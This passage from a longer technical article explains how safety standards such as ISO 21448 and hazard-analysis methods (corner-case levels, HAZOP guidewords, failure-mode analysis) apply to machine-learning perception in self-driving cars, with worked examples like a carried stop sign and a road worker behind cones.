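Uber's test car in Tempe reported no sensor fault before the crash, and the Waymo that drove into flood water had detected the water. A car can evidently be dangerous even when every part works as designed. Carmakers have an international standard for this situation, ISO 21448, and researchers have sorted difficult driving situations into levels of *corner cases*. Both cover the meaning of a scene as well as optical hazards.

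### Unsafe without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a dead camera or a software bug. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), does not make that assumption. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, and its introduction singles out those that use machine learning.

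The standard treats an accident as a chain of events that starts with a *functional insufficiency*, which is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. The insufficiency does no harm until a specific condition in a driving scenario, called a *triggering condition*, exposes it. The affected part of the system then produces a wrong or missing output, called an *output insufficiency*. This leads to *hazardous behaviour* by the car, either alone or together with errors in other parts. Harm follows only if someone is in danger at that moment and nobody regains control in time.

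In one ISO 21448 example, a car steers itself on a motorway while a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly, and another keeps the camera from detecting that the driver is distracted. A crash requires both conditions and a distracted driver. The Tesla investigation involves a similar combination, in which fog or glare can hide a vehicle while the warning to the driver also fails. Unlike the model behind CV-HAZOP, ISO 21448 includes the driver, and it also covers displays and warnings that leave the driver confused or inattentive.

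### A low sun and a carried stop sign

Two invented cases show how the chain works for an optical and a semantic trigger:

| Step | Low sun | Carried stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The sun is low and straight ahead | A worker carries a stop sign along the edge of a fast road |
| Functional insufficiency | The sensor cannot record such a range of brightness, and the specification doesn't require the car to slow down when blinded | The specification requires the car to stop at stop signs, but doesn't distinguish mounted signs from carried ones |
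| Output insufficiency | No box around a pedestrian | The label "stop sign", with no information about who is holding it |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its speed | The car brakes hard on an open road |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian | The car behind runs into it |

Engineers can break the chain of events for the low sun in several places, from the sensor to the driver warning. The carried stop sign is harder to deal with because the network labels it correctly. A car that ignored every carried sign would also drive past a school crossing guard, who holds up the same sign and must be obeyed. Developers first have to specify what distinguishes the two people, such as standing in the road and facing traffic, and then train a network to recognise the difference.

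The answers to the three questions are yes, no and yes for a pedestrian in the overexposed part of the image, and no, yes and partly for the worker. The guideword "where else" could lead an analyst to consider a stop sign in an odd place, but it doesn't suggest that the sign's meaning depends on who holds it.

The chain also gives a rough way to calculate risk:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous encounters × P(missed) × P(driver does not step in)

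Suppose a car meets 100 pedestrians against a low sun per million kilometres, fails to detect one in 50 of them, and the driver fails to step in one time in ten. There would then be 100 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 0.2, collisions per million kilometres. Engineers can estimate how often cars meet pedestrians against a low sun from the calendar, the road map and traffic counts, but they can't estimate how often cars meet carried stop signs until they think to count them.

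### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. When a tester discovers that the car brakes for carried stop signs, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. Once the developers have fixed the problem, it moves to area 1. A hazard catalogue helps with the first move by letting a team find a hazardous scenario before a car encounters it.

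Developers can't eliminate every scenario in area 3, and the standard doesn't require them to. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, they have to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is unlikely enough to encounter unknown unsafe ones. They set an *acceptance criterion* for this, such as no more than one accident per million kilometres.

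Checking such a criterion by driving requires very long distances. A car has to cover three million kilometres without an accident to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million kilometres, according to the 3/n rule used earlier for overturned lorries. If it has one accident, it has to cover about 4.7 million. If the developers then retrain the network, they need a reason to believe that the earlier kilometres still count as evidence, because the new weights may fail on different scenes.

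### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) for artificial intelligence in cars. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a car is safe. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

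*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) quotes the specification's definition of an AI model, which produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The definition covers a trained pedestrian detector but not a stereo program with hand-written rules. A developer who uses such a model has to address questions that ISO 26262 was not written for, such as whether the training data covers the situations the car will meet. The specification also includes processes for monitoring the model's performance throughout its life.

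But ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements already worked out for the whole car. Nolte and colleagues point out that it gives no method for connecting those requirements to measurements of the network. The low-sun example shows what such a connection could look like. To reduce the rate from 0.2 to 0.02 collisions per million kilometres by improving the network alone, the network must miss no more than one pedestrian in 500. To show this at 95% confidence, the developers need about 1,500 independent encounters with pedestrians against a low sun, without a miss.

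The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 was still the published one in December 2026, but ISO is revising it. Work on the new edition began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, had reached the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026. The scope published with the project repeats that of 2022, so we can't tell from it what will change for machine learning. ISO is also revising ISO 26262, and a working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* dates from March 2026.

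### Levels of corner cases

ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, and a list of corner cases sorted by kind of difficulty can help them. In 2020, Breitenstein and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen proposed such a list for cameras, with five levels ordered by how hard the cases are to detect in theory. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) added ways to detect each type and examples detailed enough to serve almost as instructions for recording them.

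The last column of the table is a comparison with the optical entries in CV-HAZOP, those on light, medium, surfaces, lens and sensor:

| Level | Example | Suggested detection method | Do optical entries cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The sun overexposes the image at a tunnel exit | Train a classifier to recognise overexposed images | Yes |
| Pixel | The camera has dead pixels | Predict how the image should move and look for spots that don't move with it | Yes |
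| Domain | Snow lies along the road, or traffic drives on the left | Measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images | Snow, but not traffic on the left |
| Object | A bear stands in a residential street | Look for areas where the network is uncertain | No |
| Scene | A tree has fallen on the road | Combine uncertainty with knowledge of where such objects usually are | No |
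| Scene | A demonstration fills the street | Count the people and compare the number with a threshold | No |
| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Predict the next video frame and compare it with the real one | No |

An optical catalogue therefore covers the pixel level and part of the domain level. The full CV-HAZOP list covers more cases. Its entry on incomplete models can lead an analyst to the bear, the guide word "where else" can lead to the fallen tree, and "more", applied to the number of objects, can lead to the demonstration. The list also includes objects that hide other objects, such as the trailer.

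For semantic hazards, the examples of Breitenstein and colleagues guide a tester better than the guidewords do. One example shows people crossing the street on crutches and with a *rollator*, a wheeled walking frame. A tester who records that scene comes close to testing the case of the person bent over a handcart. The domain level also includes a change of location, which would have prompted a test of animal recognition at new camera locations. CV-HAZOP did not help with that case.

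Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the system to radar and lidar. As Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, show in a reproduced table, the extension groups the levels into three layers:

- The *sensor layer* has a hardware level, with a broken lens or a broken lidar mirror, and a physical level, with overexposure or black cars that lidar fails to detect.
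- The *content layer* contains the domain, object and scene levels. Examples include an animal on the road and pictures of people on a billboard.
- The *temporal layer* contains scenarios that unfold over several images, such as a person breaking a traffic rule.

Heidecker and colleagues also added a *method layer* for corner cases that come from uncertainty in the method or the data distribution. A network output that changes when the image is shifted by one pixel would fit here, since nothing in the scene is unusual. However, a tester wouldn't know from the layer's name to try shifting the image.

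Once someone has described a semantic corner case, software can simulate it. Bogdoll and colleagues built a machine-readable vocabulary with 100 classes for objects, actions, weather and other parts of a scenario. A designer combines these classes to describe a scenario, and a program converts the description into a file that runs in the driving simulator CARLA. Optical cases such as dead pixels and overexposure require additional scripts that alter the simulated images. The designer still has to think of the case, such as a person carrying a stop sign, and this is the difficult step.

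The levels also depend on what counts as normal. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that existing BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving operate only in traffic jams. For a network trained on recordings of traffic jams, an empty motorway would be more unusual than a jam.

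### Starting from the sensor or from the network

Two works from 2026 start at opposite ends of the chain in ISO 21448. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, start with cameras, lidar and radar, and sort problems by their root cause into five categories:

| Category | Example | Relevant standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, or a weakening lidar laser | ISO 26262 |
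| Environmental | Glare, fog, or radar echoes that create ghost objects | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | A sensor that no longer points where the software assumes | ISO 26262 |
| Software | An error in the program that processes the raw image | ISO 26262 |
| Synergistic | Several of these causes acting together | Often both |

The distinction between the standards matters because the remedies differ. A workshop can replace a camera with dead pixels, but a new camera of the same type would be blinded by the same sun. The synergistic category is also useful because testers can use it to look for combinations of causes.

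Possenti and colleagues also published software with 94 routines that add such problems to recordings: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity, and the software labels every altered frame with the problem it added. The published examples illustrate the damage but don't measure its effect on a recognition network. The taxonomy deliberately covers only problems that arise before the data reach the network, so it has no category for a clear image that the network mislabels.

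Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start with five weaknesses of neural networks and derive a hazard from each:

- *Generalisation*: the network misses an object in conditions unlike its training data.
- *Robustness*: a small change to the input, such as a sticker made to deceive the network, causes a wrong answer.
- *Plausibility*: the network reports something impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, and the car swerves.
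- *Explainability*: engineers cannot find out why the network fails, so a dangerous weakness stays hidden.
- *Efficiency*: the answer comes too late for the car to brake.

For safety, the researchers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could still prevent it. For security, they rate the damage and how easily an attacker could cause it. They rate the security risk as high for generalisation and robustness, medium for explainability and plausibility, and medium or low for efficiency. They say the main limitation is that these ratings are based on their judgement, not on accident data.

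The safety ratings follow the procedure in ISO 26262, although ISO 21448 is the standard that covers functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms. In a table comparing nine standards and laws, Pavlitska and colleagues also mark ISO 21448 for generalisation, plausibility and robustness. Only the American standard ANSI/UL 4600 is marked for all five weaknesses.

Applied to failures from earlier sections, the two approaches complement each other:

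| Failure | Sensor-fault taxonomy | Assessment of network weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun hides a pedestrian | Environmental | Generalisation, if more training could help |
| A network labels a sleigh "car" | No category | Generalisation |
| A one-pixel shift changes the label | No category | Robustness |
| A car brakes for a carried stop sign | No category | Generalisation at most, since the label is correct |

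In ISO 21448's terms, Possenti and colleagues list faults and triggering conditions, while Pavlitska and colleagues list functional insufficiencies. A tester needs a triggering condition paired with an insufficiency, because "glare" doesn't identify which objects the network will miss and "lack of generalisation" doesn't specify what to photograph. Pairing every entry in one list with every entry in the other would still miss the sleigh and the stop sign, triggers that appear in neither list.

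### Inputs unlike the training data

A developer would find it hard to fill this gap by adding "an input unlike the training data" to the list of triggering conditions, because whether a scene meets that condition depends on the training images. Low sun, by contrast, is visible from the driver's seat. The same trailer may be a trigger for one company's car and routine for another's. A tester can't photograph "something unlike the training data" without knowing what the data lacks, and every new photograph differs from the training images in some way.

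Splitting the entry in two, using the vocabulary of ISO 21448, partly solves this problem. The flatbed trailer is the triggering condition, and the shortage of such trailers in the training data is the functional insufficiency. A tester can then find a trailer, and an engineer can count how many the data contains. This works only if someone thinks of trailers in the first place, and Wan (2025) reports in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

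Another reply is to let software measure how unusual each image is. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an image x with a correct label y for which

p(x, y) ≈ 0

where p is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish *semantic* cases, in which part of the image shows something new, from *covariate* cases, in which the whole image looks different because of weather or a sensor problem. To detect covariate cases, they average a network's features over the whole image and estimate how common the result is in the training set.

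After training on Cityscapes, the method separated images from Indian streets almost perfectly. With the threshold set to catch 95% of them, it wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary images. Those images also come from different cameras, which may have made the task easier. Simulated fog on Cityscapes' own images is a stricter test, because only the fog differs. The table gives the results for three fog densities, with the contrast calculated from the fog formula in the Tesla section. The last two columns show the average intersection over union of two segmentation networks:

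| Fog density per metre | Contrast left at 100 metres | Ordinary images wrongly flagged | Prior2Former | U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 61% | 84% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 45% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| 0.02 | 14% | 7% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

The method had the most difficulty with light fog, which did the least harm. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this supports their definition, because light fog barely differs from the training data. But three densities of one kind of fog are weak evidence for a general rule, and a network can fail badly on an image that looks almost ordinary.

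This kind of measurement can miss the carried stop sign because the sign takes up too little of the image to affect the average much. A detector for unknown objects may also miss it, because people and stop signs are both familiar. The definition also has a gap for optical hazards, since low sun stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough images of it, even though a saturated patch still contains no information about the pedestrian.

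Developers can also estimate how often a car fails without identifying the cause, just as Recht and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy that they could not explain. ISO 21448 allows this kind of evidence for area 3, including observation of the cars after their release. Nolte and colleagues argue that developers have to monitor cars in use because they can't foresee every situation, and that in severe cases they should take the whole fleet off the road until they fix the problem.

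Nolte and colleagues add that the open world creates this uncertainty for any automated car, however engineers write its software. For example, a carried stop sign would also cause an error in a program with the hand-written rule "stop at stop signs". But an engineer who reads that rule can think to ask about carried signs, which is not something they could get from reading a neural network's millions of weights.

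The objection therefore holds for catalogues, because "an input unlike the training data" doesn't lead a tester to any particular scene and so fails the third question. It doesn't invalidate ISO 21448, under which unnamed triggers can be acceptable if developers show that they are rare enough. However, a car may have to encounter a trigger on the road before anyone can add it to the catalogue.

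## Guidewords proposed for learned perception

A team needs prompts that lead it to consider cases such as a carried stop sign before a car encounters one. Most of CV-HAZOP's guidewords apply to light, air, surfaces and cameras. Since 2019, several groups have applied guidewords, or the related method of failure-mode analysis, to a neural network's outputs and to how engineers build it.

### Ten guidewords for the network's answers

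Molloy and McDermid divide a self-driving car's task into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. They apply their guidewords between "understand" and "decide", when the car has a model of its surroundings, with labels, positions and speeds. If the model differs from the real street enough to matter, they call this a *hazardous internal system state*.

They started from eleven standard guidewords. They dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which a system identifies objects matters less than what it identifies, and added "intermittent". The examples for "less" and "early" in this table are invented, and the others come from their paper:

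| Guideword | Meaning for a perception system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | A pedestrian at a crossing goes undetected |
| More | Reports more things than are relevant | Joints in the concrete count as taxiway lines |
| Less | Reports fewer things than are relevant | Two of five cyclists appear in the model |
| As well as | Reports something that isn't there | A cloud becomes a lorry |
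| Part of | Fails to report something that is there | A pedestrian half hidden by a tree goes undetected |
| Other than | Gives the wrong class | The moon becomes an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | A pedestrian walking towards the car seems to walk away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than safety requires | The car slows for a van that is still far away |
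| Late | Identifies an object too late for safety | The woman in Tempe |
| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images only, or keeps changing its class | The woman in Tempe |

Teslas have mistaken a cloud formation for a lorry and the moon for an amber light. In the first case, the car's screen showed the lorry crossing the road. Molloy and McDermid consider this probably harmless, because the false lorry disappears as the car drives on. The second error might make a car slow down on an open road, where the driver behind would not expect it to. A team looking for optical hazards would probably overlook the moon, because it is too dim to dazzle a camera.

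Molloy and McDermid write that Uber's system identified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the label at that moment was "bicycle", and the system never labelled her a pedestrian. The guidewords "late" and "intermittent" still describe the failure, and a tester who used them would have recorded how the label changed over time.

### Twenty-six ways to lose the lane

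Their main example is a camera system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They apply the guidewords to six things the system must work out: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, the direction it faces, and the lane's curvature both at the car and ahead. Six quantities and ten guidewords give 60 combinations, and they fill in 26. For each of these, they consider what could happen on a motorway, on a main road and in a town.

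"Less" applied to the curvature ahead means that the system takes a bend to be gentler than it is. The sideways acceleration in a bend is

a = v² / r

where v is the speed and r the radius of the bend. The United Nations rule that Molloy and McDermid use allows an automated steering system about 3 metres per second squared in normal driving. If the system estimates the radius at 300 metres, it can enter the bend at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour. If the real radius is 150 metres, the sideways acceleration is 6 metres per second squared, twice the limit, and the car may drift into oncoming traffic.

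An analysis like this produces what the researchers call *derived safety requirements*. One comes from applying "reverse" to the distance of the car in front. A forward-facing sensor cannot detect a car behind it, so the software should reject a negative distance. A method can be useful even for requirements that may seem obvious. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

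The tables are much less informative about causes. They list "Incorrect interpretation of Camera data" as a possible cause of all 26 deviations, and environmental factors for 14 of them. A tester can't use either phrase to choose which road to photograph. An analyst who already knows that the network misreads fresh tar as a lane marking can classify that failure under "other than", but the guideword wouldn't help anyone discover it.

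### A table of every confusion

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. A team lists the ways a component can fail, works out the causes and effects of each failure, ranks the failures by probability and severity, and then deals with the worst. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes the method this way and applies it to the camera itself.

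In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki adapted FMEA to classifiers and called the result CFMEA. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, outline the method, in which the team draws up a small tree of categories. In the example, "any" splits into "other" (background) and a foreground class, which splits into "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The network may output a broad category when it cannot classify an object more narrowly.

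A real object is then a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the network can give any of five answers. This makes 15 combinations, three of them exactly right. For each of the other 12, the analyst works out what the car would do under its driving rules and how much risk and delay that would add. If the network can't determine whether a person bent over a handcart is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the broad answer "pedestrian or cyclist" lets the car leave room for either. If it misclassifies a shop-window mannequin as a pedestrian, the car may lose time but doesn't hurt anyone.

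Filling in such a table takes no imagination, and the table includes every possible confusion between the listed categories, which a guideword can't guarantee. But its coverage depends on which categories are listed. The sample tree classes a cow as "other", so labelling a cow as background counts as correct in the table, even if the cow is standing in the lane.

Both methods mostly assess one answer at a time, although a car takes many pictures of the same object. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) argue that a single missed detection is often harmless because the car can brake a little harder afterwards. They define hazardous patterns of errors instead, such as a limit on the total time for which the system misses an obstacle as the car approaches it. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in ten of 100 frames. Missing every tenth frame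 has little effect on the car. If the detector misses ten in a row at 20 metres per second, the car travels 20 metres without reacting. The detection rate is 90% in both cases, so a test of "intermittent" has to record the order of the misses as well as their number.

### Guidewords for labels, data and layers

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, look further back, at how people produce the network. Their method, HILLS, has three levels:

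- The *system level* covers users, hardware and the flow of data, much as an ordinary HAZOP would.
- The *machine-learning life-cycle level* covers data collection, labelling, preparation, training settings and deployment.
- The *inner level* covers the network's own layers, one by one in a small network and in blocks in a large one.

At the life-cycle level, they give three old guidewords new meanings. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. For the two lower levels, they add five words:

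| New guideword | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wrong | A setting or a data value is wrong |
| Invalid | A value or data flow is invalid and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | An attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | Nobody can label some of the data |

The case study is an underwater robot that uses a camera and the object detector YOLO to find its dock. At the system level, applying the guideword "no" to the robot's action means that the robot does nothing, so the current carries it along an erratic path. One cause is that the camera sends no data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the life-cycle level, applying "wrong" to labels means that people have marked images incorrectly, which leads to low accuracy. The remedy is to check the labels against the true answers.

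One entry at the inner level covers pooling, where unsuitable settings can make the network lose information from the image. This is close to the cause of the one-pixel failures. The entry recommends that engineers consider whether they need pooling at all, but it doesn't suggest shifting an image, so a tester could read it and still miss these failures.

Qi and colleagues also try to connect the levels. If "no action" appears at one level and "no localisation" at another, they treat the shared guideword as a sign that one may cause the other. They admit that this works only if the experts use the same word for related problems, and that choosing guidewords is quite subjective. They also propose to express the connections as probabilities, but the probabilities in their example are illustrative and don't come from the robot.

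They suggest that a team can skip the inner level once it has found and dealt with all hazards at the levels above. That is hard to apply, since no team can know it has found them all. The case study shows that a team can fill in the tables, but it doesn't report how often the robot failed or whether any entry exposed a failure its developers had missed.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by Torc, a developer of self-driving lorries, uses a version of FMEA that carmakers apply to their factories. It treats the network as the product and the steps of its development as the production line. For each step, the team writes down what the step should contribute, how it can fail, why, and what good practice prevents the failure. The team then rates how severe and frequent the failure is and how easy it is to detect. The template has eleven steps, and the paper shows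 the first two, requesting data and collecting it.

These two steps could reveal that the trailer is missing from Waymo's labelled recordings. A team could ask what happens if nobody requests pictures of flatbed trailers, or if the data-collection cars never drive past a lorry depot. Someone still has to think of trailers or depots, but the team would raise the question before training rather than after a crash.

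*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank confusions between signs by how dangerous they are. Reading a limit of 60 kilometres per hour as 120 could make a car speed, so it deserves more attention than a confusion that slows the car down. A score that counts every wrong sign equally does not reflect this difference.

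Pavlitska and colleagues (2026) set reliable detection in "previously unseen driving scenarios" as the safety goal for poor generalisation. This goal does not specify a particular scene for a tester to photograph.

These proposals extend hazard analysis to training data and to confusions between classes. They list places to look for hazards. CV-HAZOP's optical entries are more concrete, because each describes something a tester can arrange in front of a camera.

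### Physics, meaning and output

The same guideword leads to quite different questions depending on what it applies to. "Other than" shows this well:

| Applied to | Parameter | Result of "other than" | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene's physics | Colour of the light | Orange street lamps replace daylight | Whether the network makes a mistake |
| The scene's meaning | Identity of a figure | A mannequin stands where a person should be | Whether the network makes a mistake |
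| The model's output | Label | The network reports "cyclist" for a pedestrian | Which scenes cause this |

The first two rows describe scenes to test but don't specify which failure to look for. The third row lists only effects, such as "missed" and "wrong class". Because one effect can have many causes, a tester can't tell from that row which scene to use.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) includes a table for a pedestrian detector that lists separately the classes of error, such as a missed pedestrian, the weaknesses in the model that lead to them, and the causes of those weaknesses. The paper notes that there may be no effective safeguard against missed objects while the car is driving, which makes it more important to find the cause during design.

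*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) lists places to look for causes. Czarnecki's slides name seven: the definition of the category, the coverage of the training scenes, the difficulty of the scene, the sensor, the labels, the trained model, and differences between the training scenes and the road. Only the sensor and part of the scene's difficulty are optical. The slides illustrate the definition of the category with the question "Pedestrian or Cyclist?", which is the same problem as with the person and the handcart. If annotators disagree about how to label people who push things on wheels, the network learns from contradictory labels.

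Guidewords for the output are still valuable because a tester can use them to decide what to record. For example, "intermittent" covers a class that changes from image to image, so a tester applying it would compare neighbouring video frames and might discover the sensitivity to small shifts. None of the ten guidewords covers confidence, but a team can add it as a parameter. "More" then means that the network's confidence is too high, which is the less visible part of the sleigh problem.

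A workable test therefore needs one prompt for the scene, to choose the picture, and another for the output, to decide what counts as a failure. Molloy and McDermid's scheme has no scene prompts for meaning, and CV-HAZOP has only a few.

### A road worker behind cones

This example is invented, and no one has run these tests on a real system. A road worker in orange clothes stands behind a row of cones at noon, facing the traffic and holding up a stop sign. The network should detect a person, a sign and some cones. The light is good and the lens is clean, so optical guidewords are of little use here.

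Suppose a team applies "other than", "part of" and "as well as" to four things: the category of the figure, its appearance, its setting, and the definition of the label. That gives 12 combinations, of which ten lead to a useful test:

| Property | Guideword | Deviation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Other than | A dummy in work clothes holds the sign | Photograph a dummy and a worker in the same place and compare the labels |
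| Category | As well as | The worker stands on the step of a parked lorry | Check that the network reports a person as well as a lorry |
| Appearance | Other than | The worker wears a dark raincoat | Photograph the same pose in both sets of clothes |
| Appearance | Part of | The cones hide the legs and the sign hides the face | Move the cones and the sign step by step, and note when the network loses the person |
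| Appearance | As well as | The worker carries a stack of cones on one shoulder | Photograph the worker with and without the stack |
| Setting | Other than | The worker stands at the exit of a car park | Repeat the original picture there |
| Setting | Part of | Some or all of the cones are missing | Remove the cones one at a time |
| Label definition | Other than | Annotators put workers in a different category from "person" | Find the workers in the training images and count their labels |
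| Label definition | Part of | The instructions don't mention hand-held signs | Have several people label 50 such pictures and count the disagreements |
| Label definition | As well as | The sign belongs to the person and is also a traffic sign | Check whether the boxes around people include what they hold |

The team drops two combinations. Applying "part of" to the category adds nothing that the hidden legs don't already cover. Applying "as well as" to the setting could add a funfair, a brass band or a herd of sheep to the roadworks, and the guideword gives no basis for choosing among them.

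Every photograph needs a comparison picture that differs only in the chosen property. The tester should also record the label, the confidence and, in a video, the time of each label change.

Removing the cones is the most interesting of these tests. If the network detects the worker among the cones but misses the same worker without them, it has probably learned to use cones as a cue for people, much as ResNet-18 used coffee as a cue for mugs. Hiding the legs is also promising, since pedestrian detectors in an earlier study missed people much more often when their leg joints were out of view.

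The last three tests need no camera because they concern the training set and its instructions. An analyst who thinks only of scenes would overlook them. Czarnecki's slides recommend measuring disagreement between annotators, and note that a reliable label may need up to six independent votes.

For the worker without cones, the answers to the three questions are no, yes and yes, provided that the team has this grid. But the grid makes the method look better than it is. Anyone who has read about coffee mugs and hidden legs will fill it in better than a team that hasn't, and the guideword "part of" did not by itself produce the idea that cones might be a cue.

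### Overlapping words and too many scenes

Molloy and McDermid admit that five of their guidewords overlap. By their definitions, a missed pedestrian fits both "no" and "part of". They consider reducing the five to two, false alarms and missed objects, but would like to keep "more" and "less" for when the system miscounts. For someone who only wants to find hazards, the overlap mainly wastes time. It is a bigger problem in HILLS, where a shared guideword is supposed to reveal a connection between levels.

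The number of combinations is a harder problem. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that a HAZOP suffers from combinatorial explosion when a team considers too many deviations or goes into too much detail. For the road worker, the category, appearance and setting can each be normal or have one of three deviations, which gives 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 scenes. Using all ten guidewords, even without including the weather, would give 11 × 11 × 11, or 1,331 scenes.

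Molloy and McDermid answer that a team can choose a suitable level of detail and skip a guideword that only repeats an earlier result. This keeps the tables short, but it leaves combinations untested, such as a dark raincoat at a car park. Software testers partly solve this problem with *pairwise testing*. Sixteen well-chosen scenes out of the 64 can include every pair of deviations from different properties at least once. However, 15 of the 16 scenes then contain two or three deviations, so testers need further pictures to trace the cause of a failure.

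The third difficulty is that the results are specific to one training set, as with the flatbed trailers. Molloy and McDermid accept this. They want the analysis done once the developers have chosen the sensors and the type of network, and they expect the analysis to influence the choice of training data. They also point out that a software update can change a car's behaviour overnight.

A team can reduce the problem by keeping its list of prompts separate from its test results. "Clothes other than expected" can stay on the list for every network, while a pass or fail applies only to the version tested. Running old photographs through a new network takes little work compared with thinking of what to photograph. The photographs become less useful as tests if developers train on them, because the network may then recognise the workers in them and still miss others.

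Molloy and McDermid also reply to the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway. They say that cars already on the road make these mistakes, so in practice the problems get through. This is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that guidewords would have stopped the problems, since a carmaker may know about a weakness and fail to correct it. Their reply to concerns about the cost of the work is more convincing. Aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them when a design changes, as Airbus did when it gave the A380 steerable landing gear. Carmakers could share an analysis of lane keeping in the same way.

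### Whether two teams would find the same hazards

According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the ability of the analyst and on how the team members work together. That makes it important to know how much two teams would agree, and a comparison of their lists would also give a rough idea of what both had missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 40, with 20 in common. Together they have found 50, so they agree on 40% of them. If the teams worked independently and all hazards were equally easy to find, the total would be about

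N ≈ 30 × 40 / 20 = 60

and ten hazards would remain undiscovered. Biologists count fish in a lake this way. In practice some hazards are easier to find than others, so both teams find the easy ones, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low.

Neither Molloy and McDermid nor Qi and colleagues report such a comparison. In 2022, Molloy and McDermid were applying their guidewords to a small delivery robot in a university building to get initial feedback, but their paper gives no results from that work. Qi and colleagues demonstrated HILLS on the underwater robot themselves. Czarnecki's slides mention a CFMEA case study that assesses safety and progress under a driving policy. It tests whether the method can be carried out, but not whether other people would produce the same table.

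Safety analysis methods can be compared in controlled experiments. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) is an example from ordinary safety-critical software, and FMEA is among the methods it covers. For learned perception, an experimenter could give several teams of good engineers the same network and the same number of photographs to take, let only half of the teams use the guidewords, and count the different failures that each team's photographs expose. The teams without the guidewords would provide the comparison that has been missing since 2015.
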